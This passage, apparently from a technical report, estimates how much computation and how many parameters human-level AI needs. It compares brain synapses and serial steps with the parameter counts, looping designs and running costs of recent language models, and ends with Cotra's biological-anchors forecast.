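A machine needs fewer stored weights if it can use the same weight for many connections. Image-recognition networks do this with filters, which are small grids of weights that each detect one feature, such as an edge at a certain angle. The network applies each filter at every position in the picture.

The first layer of AlexNet, the network from 2012, has 96 filters. Each covers a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so together they have

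96 × 11 × 11 × 3 = 34,848 weights.

The network applies the same filters at 55 × 55 = 3,025 positions. If it learned separate filters for each position, the layer would need about 105 million weights. Sharing the filters cuts storage by a factor of 3,025, but the layer does about 105 million multiplications either way.

The brain can't share a synapse like this, because a synapse joins two particular cells, so each patch of visual cortex probably has to learn to detect edges for itself. Cannell points out that this also makes learning harder, since what one patch learns doesn't help the others. A computer can copy the weights wherever it needs them, or process each part of the picture in turn with the same unit.

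A chip engineer objected to Byrnes that sharing weights saves less than it seems to, because units working in parallel each need a copy of them close by. That is true of fast local memory, but a chip needs one copy per processor, not one per position in the picture. Rubin has 224 main processing blocks. If each held its own copy of AlexNet's first-layer filters at one byte per weight, the copies would total about 8 megabytes, and main memory would still need only one copy.

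This may not save much across the whole brain. Byrnes gives no equally neat example outside the visual cortex, and even if sharing removed every weight there, more than four-fifths of the neocortex's weights would remain. An estimate based on the association cortex already leaves out most of the visual areas, so subtracting the same saving from it would be double counting.

Weight sharing helps with language too, because a language model applies the same weights to every token in a text. But people may already get much of that benefit. A reader moves their eyes to bring each word in turn onto the small central part of the retina that gives sharp vision, and largely the same circuits then recognise every word.

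### Fewer operations in exchange for more steps

Speed could also reduce the total work by making it practical to use methods that need fewer operations but have to do them one after another. Suppose, for example, that a machine has to find a number in a sorted list of 1,000 numbers. With 1,000 units, it can compare the target with every entry at once and finish in a single step.

A single unit can instead start in the middle of the list. If the target is larger than the middle entry, the unit can ignore the lower half, and if it is smaller, the upper half. The unit then repeats this on the remaining half. Each comparison halves the list, so ten comparisons are enough, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. This takes ten times as many steps but only a hundredth of the operations.

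A machine can also compromise between the two. With two rounds, for example, it first compares the target with 31 entries spread evenly through the list, which narrows the search to a gap of at most 31 entries, and then checks all of those at once.

| Rounds, one after another | Comparisons in total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 62 |
| 3 | 28 |
| 10 | 10 |

A second round removes 94% of the work, and the next eight together save only 52 more comparisons. A brain whose steps take 10 milliseconds could do all ten rounds in a tenth of a second, so methods like this one reduce work without needing a fast machine. To beat the brain through speed, a method would have to keep saving work over hundreds or thousands of steps.

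#### Work, depth and Brent's bound

Computer scientists describe this trade-off with two numbers. The work *W* of a computation is its total number of operations, and its depth *D* is the length of its longest chain of steps that each depend on the one before. Searching the list all at once has a work of 1,000 and a depth of 1, while repeated halving has a work and depth of 10.

In 1974 Richard Brent showed how long a computation takes on *p* processors that each do one operation per tick:

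time ≤ *W* / *p* + *D*.

This is because the operations can be sorted into *D* levels, each of which depends only on results from earlier levels. A level with *w* operations takes *w* / *p* ticks, rounded up, and the rounding adds less than one tick. All the levels together therefore take *W* / *p* ticks plus at most *D* more.

Adding 1,024 numbers in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs and so on, takes 1,023 additions in ten levels. With 32 processors, the bound is 1,023 / 32 + 10, or about 42 ticks. More processors shrink the first term, but the calculation still takes at least ten ticks.

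For one second of thought, take a work of 10¹⁴ operations and a depth of 100, which allows 10 milliseconds per step. On 10⁵ processors the bound is

10¹⁴ / 10⁵ + 100 = 10⁹ + 100 ticks,

or one second at a billion ticks a second. The work accounts for practically all of it. The two terms become equal only with 10¹² processors, when the second of thought would take 200 ticks. But Brent's bound treats moving data as free. That many processors would take up the silicon of almost two million H100s, and light travels only 60 metres in 200 ticks.

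A fast enough serial machine can match a parallel one by doing each level's operations in turn, but the bound also shows that a slow parallel machine can't always match a fast serial one. A million steps, each depending on the last, take a thousandth of a second at a billion steps a second, but nearly three hours at 10 milliseconds a step, however many units there are. The slow machine can keep up only if someone finds a method with fewer sequential steps.

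For some calculations, nobody knows how to get the answer sooner by using more computers. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner designed "time-lock puzzles" around a calculation that repeatedly squares a number and keeps the remainder after a division. They chose it because they knew of no way for someone without a secret number to speed it up by adding computers. People don't need such calculations to think, though, and can't do them in their heads.

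### The hundred-step rule

In 1982 Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used the slowness of neurons to argue that the brain must work in parallel. As Fodor and Pylyshyn explain the argument in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), a neuron takes tens of milliseconds to fire, and people recognise a word or a picture in well under a second. The brain therefore has time for only about 100 steps in a row, while a conventional program might need thousands or millions of instructions for the same task.

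A system that has time for only a few steps in sequence can save steps by storing results and reusing them. In *Cached Thoughts* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that anyone programming billions of very slow processors would do this constantly. If the brain works this way, it uses large amounts of memory partly because it has time for so few steps.

Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the view that thought consists of operations on structured symbols, as in a computer program. They objected that the rule applies to the brain's hardware and not to the kind of program it runs. Most programs on computers of their day ran one instruction at a time, even though electrical activity went on throughout the machine at every moment. They also doubted that spikes are always the right thing to count, since dendrites have chemical processes on many timescales. They argued that the rule "excludes nothing", and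 that a symbolic system could run many processes in parallel anyway.

The length of the chain also depends on what counts as a step. In lecture notes on the argument, the philosopher Ron Mallon gives the example of printing a document, which takes the user one button press but requires the computer to print every letter.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, answered with a deliberately bad way to add two numbers: take 1 from the second, add 1 to the first, and repeat until the second reaches zero. Adding a million and a million this way would take a million steps, but most people can do it in less than a second, so the brain can't be using this method. They argue that a limit of 1,000 or 10,000 steps, instead of 100, would still rule out many programs.

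Chater and Oaksford are right that the 100-step rule excludes a lot. But it doesn't limit the total work, because billions of neurons can be active in each step. It also doesn't show that a machine must solve the same problems in so few steps.

The rule also applies only to tasks that people finish within about a second. Someone who spends ten hours reviewing a paper has time for 3.6 million steps of 10 milliseconds. In *The human Turing machine* (2011), Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues propose that conscious reasoning is a slow series of steps, each involving a huge amount of parallel activity. In their model, groups of neurons representing possible next steps gather evidence at the same time until one group reaches a threshold. The step it represents then changes what is in working memory, and the process repeats.

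Experiments support the idea that people carry out mental steps one after another. When people do two simple tasks in quick succession, they respond more slowly to the second, even if the tasks involve different senses and different parts of the body. But the steps overlap a little. When people add 2 to a number and then compare the result with 5, they seem to begin comparing before they have finished adding.

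### Whether a fast serial unit would help

Cannell believes the brain is close to the best possible design for its energy budget. It can recognise a complicated scene in a dozen to a hundred steps, which he considers close to the minimum. He also argues that serial hardware doesn't scale. A purely serial computer 10 centimetres square would do only a few billion operations a second on any program that fetched data from random places in its memory. He calculates that parallel hardware of the same size could do up to about 16 orders of magnitude more.

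A reader objected that there might be a method of recognising images that uses far fewer operations but needs 1,000 steps in a row. Evolution could never have found such a method, because neurons are too slow to use it, so the brain's efficiency isn't evidence that none exists. AI researchers haven't found one either, but they took the idea of neural networks from the brain. The reader thought it plausible that long chains of steps don't help much with images, but was less sure about reasoning and planning.

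Cannell replied that serial methods do tend to need fewer operations, but only slightly fewer. Textbook comparisons also count every memory access the same. On a flat chip, the distance to a piece of data and the energy needed to fetch it both grow with the square root of the memory's size. When he includes that energy, he expects parallel methods with local memory to do better, though they need more memory.

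The sorted list is a useful test of this reply. Suppose moving data past one entry and making one comparison each take one unit of work. Repeatedly halving a list of a million entries then takes 20 fetches, each across at most about 1,000 entries, or about 20,000 units in total. Comparing all the entries at once takes at least a million. For a list of 1,000 entries, the totals are about 320 and 1,000. Distance reduces the serial method's advantage but doesn't remove it, and the advantage still grows with the length of the list.

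The reader's next example was about memory. A program that has to calculate the sine of an angle in two ticks must look up the answer in an enormous table. With ten ticks, it can simplify the angle first and use a much smaller table, and with 200 it may need no table. The reader suggested that an AI might combine a large parallel processor with a small, fast serial one for the parts of thought that benefit from long chains of steps. The reader also raised the possibility that the brain wastes memory or loses ability because it has to work around those parts.

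#### How much of thought is parallel

A serial unit can greatly reduce the number of operations only if serial methods can replace most of the brain's work. If they replaced a twentieth of that work and needed no operations of their own, the total would fall by 5%. To cut the total tenfold, they would have to replace at least nine-tenths of the work.

Much of what the brain does seems unsuited to this. Repeated halving works because one comparison rules out half the list. Recognising a face in bad light depends on many weak clues, none of which rules out half the people someone knows. Cannell thinks that much of the brain's computation, perhaps most, amounts to multiplying a list of signals by a table of weights. The multiplications can all happen at once, and adding the results in pairs takes only 14 more rounds for a neuron with 10,000 inputs.

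Errors are another reason for a brain to avoid long chains of steps. Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient* explains that a computer needs high precision at every step because mistakes accumulate and grow. If each step had a 1% chance of failing and no errors were corrected, a chain of 100 steps would succeed 37% of the time and a chain of 1,000 almost never. This problem is much smaller for digital machines. The brain's chains may therefore be short as much because its parts are noisy as because of the nature of thinking.

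Engineers have had fast chips for decades and still build wide, fairly shallow networks. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* describes a typical language model as having about 100 layers with at least two multiplications of large tables in each, or some 200 steps in a row per token. This is close to Feldman and Ballard's 100 steps, but it's weak evidence about the nature of thought because the engineers borrowed from the brain and then designed for chips that are best at parallel work.

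The strongest case for a serial unit comes from tasks that people do badly in their heads, such as long division or checking every branch of a plan. People already use computers for these, and an AI system can do the same by writing a program and running it. Each Rubin rack already has the hardware for this, with 36 conventional processors alongside its 72 AI chips. Running programs gives the system abilities that people lack, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the compute needed for the rest of its thinking.

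A fast serial unit might therefore make some kinds of reasoning much more efficient, but nobody has shown that it would cut the brain's total work by an order of magnitude. Until someone does, estimates of the compute needed to run human-level AI shouldn't be lowered to account for it.

### Thinking faster and thinking better

Some writers use the speed of chips to argue that machines will think much faster than people. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with neurons that spike at most 100 times a second. They write that even if imitating one spike took 1,000 transistor operations, a machine could run human-quality thought 10,000 times faster.

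That ratio describes the speed of one part. A whole mind would run that much faster only if the machine had enough parts working at once. If a second of thought takes 10¹⁴ operations, running 10,000 times faster takes 10¹⁸ operations per second, plus the bandwidth to supply them with weights.

Delays inside the chip matter as well. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* works through the case of the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020 with a clock of about 1.4 billion ticks a second. Reading from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and multiplying two tables of any size takes at least 4.5 microseconds. A multiplication large enough to use the chip well takes about 100 microseconds, so for one token

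200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds.

At 20 milliseconds per token, the chip can generate 50 tokens a second for any one user. That is perhaps 20 times as fast as a person types, even though the chip's clock runs more than a million times faster than a neuron can fire. The chip can work on many other texts in the same 20 milliseconds, but it has to generate the tokens of each text one after another. Newer hardware and smaller models have shorter delays, so 50 tokens a second is not a lasting limit.

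Adding hardware can make a machine faster. One commenter imagined a machine with a separate multiplier for each of a language model's 175 billion weights, and estimated that it could run about a million times faster than the brain. It would need as much silicon as 310,000 H100s. A machine with a multiplier for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would need the silicon of about 180 million H100s. Heat is also an obstacle, because power use rises in proportion to speed. Cannell calculates that a machine as small and efficient as the brain would use 10 watts at a thousand ticks a second. At a billion ticks a second, it would use 10 megawatts and be hotter than the surface of the sun.

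Speed alone doesn't improve thinking. A machine that took the same steps as a human reviewer but 100 times faster would finish a ten-hour review in six minutes, and the review would be no better. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight.

Extra time does help when a system can use it to try more possibilities and check them. Another commenter on the post about clock speeds recalls that in 1997 Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to match the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Programs on ordinary computers were weaker under normal time limits but could play as well as the best people if they had far longer to think. This worked because the programs already had the rules of chess and a way to judge positions. A system that has never learned chemistry can't work out how to make a drug just by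 thinking longer, though it could use the time to read a textbook.

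## What AI models show about size and serial steps

AI models give more direct evidence than brains about how many connections a task needs, because developers can count a model's parameters exactly and anyone can check what the model does. If a model can do a task, a network of its size is large enough, given the same training and time to work.

### Parameters and synapses

Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* catalogues models whose developers publish the parameters. No entry from September to November 2026 is larger than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At the working value of 0.9 × 10¹⁴, the association cortex has about 32 times as many synapses as Kimi K3.1 Pro has parameters, and the whole brain has about 71 times as many.

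Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only 104 billion of its parameters, or 3.7% of the total, for each token. It is a mixture of experts, which means that many of its layers contain alternative blocks of weights, or "experts", and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Its router picks 16 out of 896, and two more are always on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the savings with Mixtral, an older model with 47 billion parameters. Mixtral does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 13 billion, but it needs enough memory for all 47 billion.

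Parameters differ from synapses, though. Olin-Ammentorp (2025) grants in *More than MACs* that equating the release of chemicals at a synapse with multiplying two numbers is "undoubtedly reductive." A synapse's strength also keeps changing throughout life, while a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training.

The two also differ in how much they store. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured how many facts language models could learn from controlled datasets and found a limit of about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, Kimi K3.1 Pro could hold 5.6 × 10¹² bits. The synapses of the association cortex, at 4.7 bits each, could hold about 75 times as much. But the highest estimate of what a person has learned, Byrnes's 100 gigabytes, is about 10¹² bits, well below the model's capacity. Which comparison matters depends on whether thought needs the brain's surplus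 capacity.

#### Estimates for closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated them from how many obscure facts the models could recall. Li first tested 93 open models of known size on 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty, such as what year a little-known museum opened. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li used this relation to estimate a closed model's size from its score, with a 90% range from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate.

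Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters (range 1.5 to 15.1 trillion) and Claude Fable 5 has 3.5 trillion (range 1.1 to 11.2 trillion). The method underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer. It gives Claude Opus 4.8 only 236 billion parameters, far fewer than earlier versions, which Li attributes to refusals rather than a smaller model. Even the top of the range for GPT-5.5 is a sixth of the number of synapses in the association cortex.

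### What the models cost to run

At the usual two operations per active parameter for each token,

running compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per second.

The table applies this to four models from Raschka's catalogue at 50 tokens a second, which is several times as fast as people talk. The last column gives the speed at which one copy would use 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith estimates is probably enough to match the brain.

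| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active (billions) | FLOP/s at 50 tokens per second | Tokens per second at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2,800 | 104 | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 4,800 |
| Meituan's largest listed model | 1,600 | 48 | 4.8 × 10¹² | 10,400 |
| Mistral's largest listed model | 1,000 | 52 | 5.2 × 10¹² | 9,600 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 770 | 49 | 4.9 × 10¹² | 10,200 |

All four use 1% of Carlsmith's figure or less. Kimi K3.1 Pro is close to the low case for the association cortex, 9 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and well below the central case of 2.7 × 10¹⁴. A closed model could use more compute. If GPT-5.5 had 4.7 trillion parameters and used all of them for every token, running it at 50 tokens a second would take 4.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If it used 4% of them, roughly the share the open models use, it would take 1.9 × 10¹³.

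The rule leaves out the work of comparing each token with the text before it, which grows with the length of the text and can add a good deal of computation in very long documents. It also doesn't account for memory. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill the memory of ten Nvidia Rubin chips, although a small fraction of one chip's computing power could do the arithmetic.

Olin-Ammentorp divides the brain's 20 watts by a normal speaking rate of 200 words a minute to get 6 joules per word, and finds that 12 language models on recent Nvidia chips used less energy per word. This was possible only because the chips served many users at once, which a brain doesn't have to do.

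### What the models do, and under what conditions

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. They also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve a certain basic logic problem must grow exponentially with the problem's size. *Hostages* (Mordecki, 2026), a mathematician's essay on the state of the profession, describes language models as tools that now write programs and prove mathematicians' theorems. Mordecki also thinks hardly anyone still disputes that machines can pass Turing's test.

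This is strong evidence that work at the top of an intellectual field doesn't need a parameter for every synapse. It isn't conclusive, because the developers haven't published the sizes of the models behind the most famous results, and an unreleased model could be larger than any in Li's study. But such a model would need 32 times as many parameters as Kimi K3.1 Pro to match the number of synapses in the association cortex.

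#### Many copies and long runs

A result may come from many copies of a model working for days, in which case the size of one copy understates what the result took. According to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), in The Quantum Insider, a start-up's research system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem in quantum computing, on the third day of a run. Suppose such a system used a model with Kimi K3.1 Pro's active parameters. One copy writing 50 tokens a second for three days would do

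2 × (1.04 × 10¹¹) × 50 × 259,200 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would do the same number of operations in 45 minutes. A thousand copies would do as many as the brain does in 750 hours, or a little over four months of a mathematician's full-time work. Long runs with many copies may therefore use no more operations than a person working on the same problem. The comparison shifts tenfold if the brain's true figure is 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁶.

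Some results take much less. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The company then published solutions or partial progress on 372 of them, according to Retraction Watch. That 9% success rate is remarkable for open problems. Mathematics suits these systems because a computer can check many proofs, so failures do little harm, whereas much ordinary work has no such check.

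#### Far more reading than a person does

The amount of training text is a more serious difficulty. Mordecki puts the training text of the largest models at around 10¹³ words or tokens, while a person meets perhaps 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood, so the models are trained on at least ten thousand times as much. A network of 10¹² parameters might be large enough for thought only if it can learn from that much text, and a machine that had to learn from as few words as people do might need to be larger.

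Size alone probably wouldn't close the gap, however. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, use the standard formula for how well a language model predicts text:

loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β.

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The loss falls as predictions improve. Because the terms add, a larger *N* can shrink only the middle one. Even an infinitely large network would still have the full last term, which comes from having too little text. People must have some advantage besides size, such as a better way of learning or the information they get from what they see and do. The formula describes current networks trained on text, so a different learning method might make better use of extra connections.

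#### What the models still do poorly

The known weaknesses of AI models fit this account. In 2025 Olin-Ammentorp wrote that the main faults of AI systems include poor long-term learning and high test scores that don't carry over to real work. People can immediately use and retain what they learn, while a model needs a separate round of training to change its weights. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that training a model with 10 billion parameters takes as much energy as a human body uses in 25 years. In November 2026 Mordecki wrote that AI didn't yet seem able to create new mathematical theories or pose essentially new problems, but expected that it eventually would.

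Thought, as defined in this report, includes learning on the job. So the models show that about 10¹² to 10¹³ parameters are probably enough for much expert reasoning, but they don't yet show that this is enough for everything an ordinary worker does over a year.

### The case for a quadrillion parameters

In *Physical Foundation Models*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that human-like intelligence may need far more. They propose building trained networks directly into materials such as patterned glass, which might hold 10¹⁵ or even 10¹⁸ parameters, and they give biology as one reason to want networks that large. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, and its neurons behave in more complicated ways than artificial ones, so they write that one could reasonably suppose human-level intelligence needs 10¹⁵ parameters, or perhaps 10¹⁸ or 10²¹. They don't claim to know whether future AI will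 require such large models.

The first premise is sound, since counting only the association cortex barely changes the figure of 10¹⁴ synapses. But the argument's assumption that a machine needs at least one parameter per synapse is doubtful, because people seem to have learned far less than their synapses could store, and a machine can use one weight in many places.

The step from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ and beyond depends on the complexity of neurons. The best evidence for it is the seven-layer network that Beniaguev's team needed to imitate one pyramidal neuron. That network has roughly nine million weights. If each of the cortex's 16 billion neurons needed a separate network of this kind, the total would be

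(9 × 10⁶) × (1.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁷ parameters.

But much of what the network had to learn is how membranes and receptors work, which is largely the same in every neuron of a given type. A simulation could store one description of each type, plus each neuron's own connections. Complicated neurons would then greatly increase the number of operations but hardly change the number of parameters. The argument holds only if learning makes neurons of the same type differ in many ways that matter.

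For proving theorems, 10¹² parameters now seem to be enough, or nearly enough. Wright and colleagues question whether that many could be enough, given what we know about the brain. Their argument is stronger for a machine that learns continually from little data, since current models are weak at that and nobody knows what the brain's extra synapses contribute to it.

Needing 10¹⁵ parameters wouldn't put human-level AI out of reach. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of about 3,500 Rubin chips, or 48 racks. Needing 10¹⁸ would be a much greater obstacle. Wright and colleagues calculate that a computer reading a trillion bits a second would take 90 days to go through such a model once.

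### Running the same weights again

A designer can also give a network more steps instead of more parameters. In a looped model, the text passes through the same layers several times. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers convert the text into lists of numbers, a block of four layers then processes those numbers repeatedly, and two final layers choose the next token. With 32 loops, each token goes through

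2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers,

although the model stores only eight. During training the team varied the number of loops at random around an average of about 32, so that users could later choose how many to run.

The loops mattered most for arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the finished model solved none with a single loop and 35% to 42% with 32, depending on how strict the scoring was about answer format. Because a model trained with many loops is at a disadvantage when limited to one, the team also trained a twin that always made a single pass. After 180 billion tokens each, the looped model solved 10.2% of the maths problems and the twin solved 2.2%. On SciQ, which mostly tests recall of scientific facts, the scores were much closer in relative terms, at 80.6% and 73.2%.

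However, the looped model did far more arithmetic than its twin. Its repeated block has 1.5 billion parameters and ran 32 times, so each token took about as much arithmetic as in an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters. The table gives the same comparison for other looped models, assuming that the Ouro models run all their weights four times.

| Looped model | Parameters stored | Operations match an ordinary model of | Performance matches an ordinary model of |
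|---|---|---|---|
| Schwethelm and colleagues, 4 loops | 0.41 billion | 1 billion | 0.58 billion |
| Ouro, smaller version, 4 loops | 1.4 billion | 5.6 billion | 4 billion |
| Ouro, larger version, 4 loops | 2.6 billion | 10.4 billion | 8 billion |
| Geiping and colleagues, 32 loops | 3.5 billion | 50 billion | about 7 billion, but better at maths |

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the Ouro models on 7.7 trillion tokens. Differences in training data may explain part of the models' success against those of other developers. In every row, looping saved memory but took more operations than an ordinary model of equal ability. Looping therefore helps a machine that is short of memory, but it doesn't lower an estimate of running compute in FLOP/s.

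#### What one loop is worth

Schwethelm and colleagues measured the exchange rate directly. They trained 116 small models in which the middle block ran one, two, four or eight times. Whenever they added loops they made the block shorter, so every token still went through 20 layers and cost about the same. If a repeated block were as good as new ones, all the models would have predicted text equally well. Instead, the looped ones did worse, and the results fitted a simple rule in which a block that runs *r* times is worth *r*^0.46 different blocks:

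4 loops: 4^0.46 ≈ 1.9 blocks

8 loops: 8^0.46 ≈ 2.6 blocks.

The exponent depends on the model's design and training. Improving how information passes from one loop to the next raised it to 0.65, while a common training shortcut lowered it to 0.38. If the original rule held far beyond the tested range, one block would need about 150 loops to match ten blocks. That much extra computation would be worthwhile only if memory were very scarce.

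Loops may help more with reasoning than with predicting text. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent differences on maths and reasoning tests, but their models may have been too small to reveal any. They cite an earlier comparison at equal compute in which looped models did worse than ordinary ones on stored knowledge but as well or better on reasoning.

Later work hasn't settled how much models can gain from looping. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) added loops to pretrained models and improved their reasoning. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) calls the gains from running extra loops unreliable. *Parcae* (2026) found regular patterns in how looped models improve, but only in small models.

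Companies have started to use the method cautiously, with far fewer than 32 loops. GLM-5.4, a November 2026 model with about 750 billion parameters, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, according to Raschka. Inkling 2 Mini runs half of its 24 layers three times, and a 4-billion-parameter model from Nvidia runs 20 of its 36 blocks twice.

### Tiny networks on puzzles

The Tiny Recursive Model in *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) goes furthest in replacing parameters with serial steps. It has only two layers and 5 to 7 million parameters. It stores the puzzle, its current answer and some working notes. In each round, the network updates the notes six times and then the answer once, and goes through this cycle three times. Each update uses both layers, so a round runs through 42 layers in sequence. The model does up to 16 rounds.

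Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it on 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles, each shuffled in 1,000 ways, and tested it on 423,000 others. It solved 87.4% of them. A network with 27 million parameters that answered in one go solved none, and neither did DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters. Accuracy depended on the number of layers in a round:

| Layers in a round | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
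| 7 | 63.2% |
| 20 | 81.9% |
| 42 | 87.4% |
| 72 | 84.2% |

A four-layer version with twice as many parameters did worse, solving 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that it fitted the few training examples too closely, but has no theory of why recursion helps so much.

The same approach solved 85.3% of a set of large mazes. On ARC-AGI-1, a test of inferring a rule from two or three pairs of coloured grids, it scored 44.6%, compared with 37.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tiny model beat many large ones, but a specially adapted system based on Grok-4 scored 79.6%.

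These puzzles need very little knowledge. The rules of Sudoku fit in a sentence, and an ordinary program of a few dozen lines can solve any Sudoku by trying possibilities and backing up. Jolicoeur-Martineau also trained a separate network for each kind of puzzle, and the version that did best at Sudoku solved no mazes. The results show that a task with simple rules and long chains of deduction can require many steps but very few parameters. We can infer little from them about reviewing a paper, which takes knowledge of a whole field.

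### When only more steps will do

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) argues that for many important problems, no practical increase in model size can make up for too few steps. It calls a problem parallel if a network of manageable width can solve it in a number of steps that grows very slowly with the size of the problem, and inherently serial otherwise. An example of a serial problem is finding the final output of a long circuit of logic gates. Each gate needs the outputs of earlier ones, so the gates seem to have to be worked out in order.

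An ordinary language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of serial steps before it produces a token. If a problem needs more, the model can write down an intermediate result and continue from there, as reasoning models do. Without those extra steps, a network would need to be exponentially larger and train on exponentially more data. This argument assumes that some problems an ordinary computer can solve quickly are inherently serial, which is widely believed but unproven.

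Liu and colleagues support the hypothesis with experiments by other groups. In one, networks learned to control a simulated human body. A network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096 units, although the second had roughly a hundred times as many weights. In another, language models solved maths problems with a fixed budget of tokens. One long chain of reasoning gave better answers than many short attempts followed by a vote.

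They also state the limits of the idea. The idea concerns the hardest cases of a problem, but the cases people meet may be easy to split up, and an approximate answer found in parallel may be good enough. For some problems, the main obstacle is the number of possibilities to search, not the length of the chain of steps.

The hypothesis that parameters can't replace steps on serial problems is convincing for multi-step deduction. But it doesn't imply that steps can replace parameters on other problems, or that a machine needs longer chains of steps than people already use when they think for hours.

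### Facts still need parameters

Extra steps help little with facts that a network never stored. Zhu and colleagues found that their looped models stored about two bits per parameter, the same as ordinary ones. The loops helped the models use their knowledge, such as by combining several facts to answer one question.

Longer reasoning has the same limitation. Li compared 30 models with and without written-out reasoning, or "thinking". Thinking raised the average score on the factual questions by only 2.3 percentage points, and 12 of the 30 models gained nothing or did worse. It helped most on questions of medium difficulty, probably by helping models recall facts they had stored but didn't produce at once. The benefit disappeared on the most obscure questions.

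The number of facts a model knows rises with its total number of parameters, including those that a given token doesn't use. Among Li's mixture-of-experts models, total size accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active size for 41%. By a published estimate that Li cites, the size a model needs for a given level of general ability halves every three and a half months. Li found no clear decrease in the size needed for a given level of factual knowledge across 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026. The result is uncertain enough that this size could still be halving about every 14 months, so it doesn't prove that models can't store more facts per parameter.

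By this standard, people don't need to know many facts. At two bits per parameter, Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers would fit in half a billion parameters, and Byrnes's upper limit in 500 billion.

A machine can also look facts up. Geiping and colleagues tested this with OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. Their looped model answered 38.2% correctly from memory and 49.2% when the prompt included a relevant fact. They interpret this as a sign that the model could reason well but had memorised little. However, several ordinary models gained just as much from the same help. The test therefore supports the claim that looking facts up can replace storing them more than the claim that loops make a model better at using facts.

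## From brain counts to forecasts of human-level AI

The simplest way to forecast human-level AI from an estimate of the brain's computing power is to find the year when a computer that fast will be affordable. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. In 1999 Kurzweil used an estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. He expected a $1,000 computer to match it around 2020 and machines to pass the Turing test by 2029.

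Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure by 2002 and Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008, but nobody knew how to program one to think. Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts also assume that someone will have the right software soon after the hardware becomes affordable. Moravec argued that AI programs tend to improve as fast as researchers get better machines. Kurzweil expected brain scans to show how the brain's own programs work.

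Developers now get the software by training, which takes far more computation than running the finished system, so a computer fast enough to run a mind may be much too slow to train one. Training GPT-3 on the kind of computer that can run it would take tens to hundreds of years, according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. A commenter on the blog attributes Moravec's failed forecast to this difference between training and running.

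### Cotra's Biological Anchors model

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, instead estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020, and then when developers could afford that training. TAI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This target differs slightly from human-level AI, since a system could transform the economy without matching people at everything.

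Cotra's calculation starts with a brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. She multiplied this by ten because she judged the network designs of 2020 to be less efficient than the brain's. Her hypothetical machine does 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much information as a person does in a second. For a language model, a subjective second is three or four words, according to Epoch AI's guide to her report.

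The next step is the number of parameters. Most networks do between 1 and 100 operations per parameter on each pass, and Cotra expected her machine to need somewhere between one pass every ten seconds and ten passes a second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second. She settled on about 30:

10¹⁶ ÷ 30 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters,

which is close to the brain's number of synapses.

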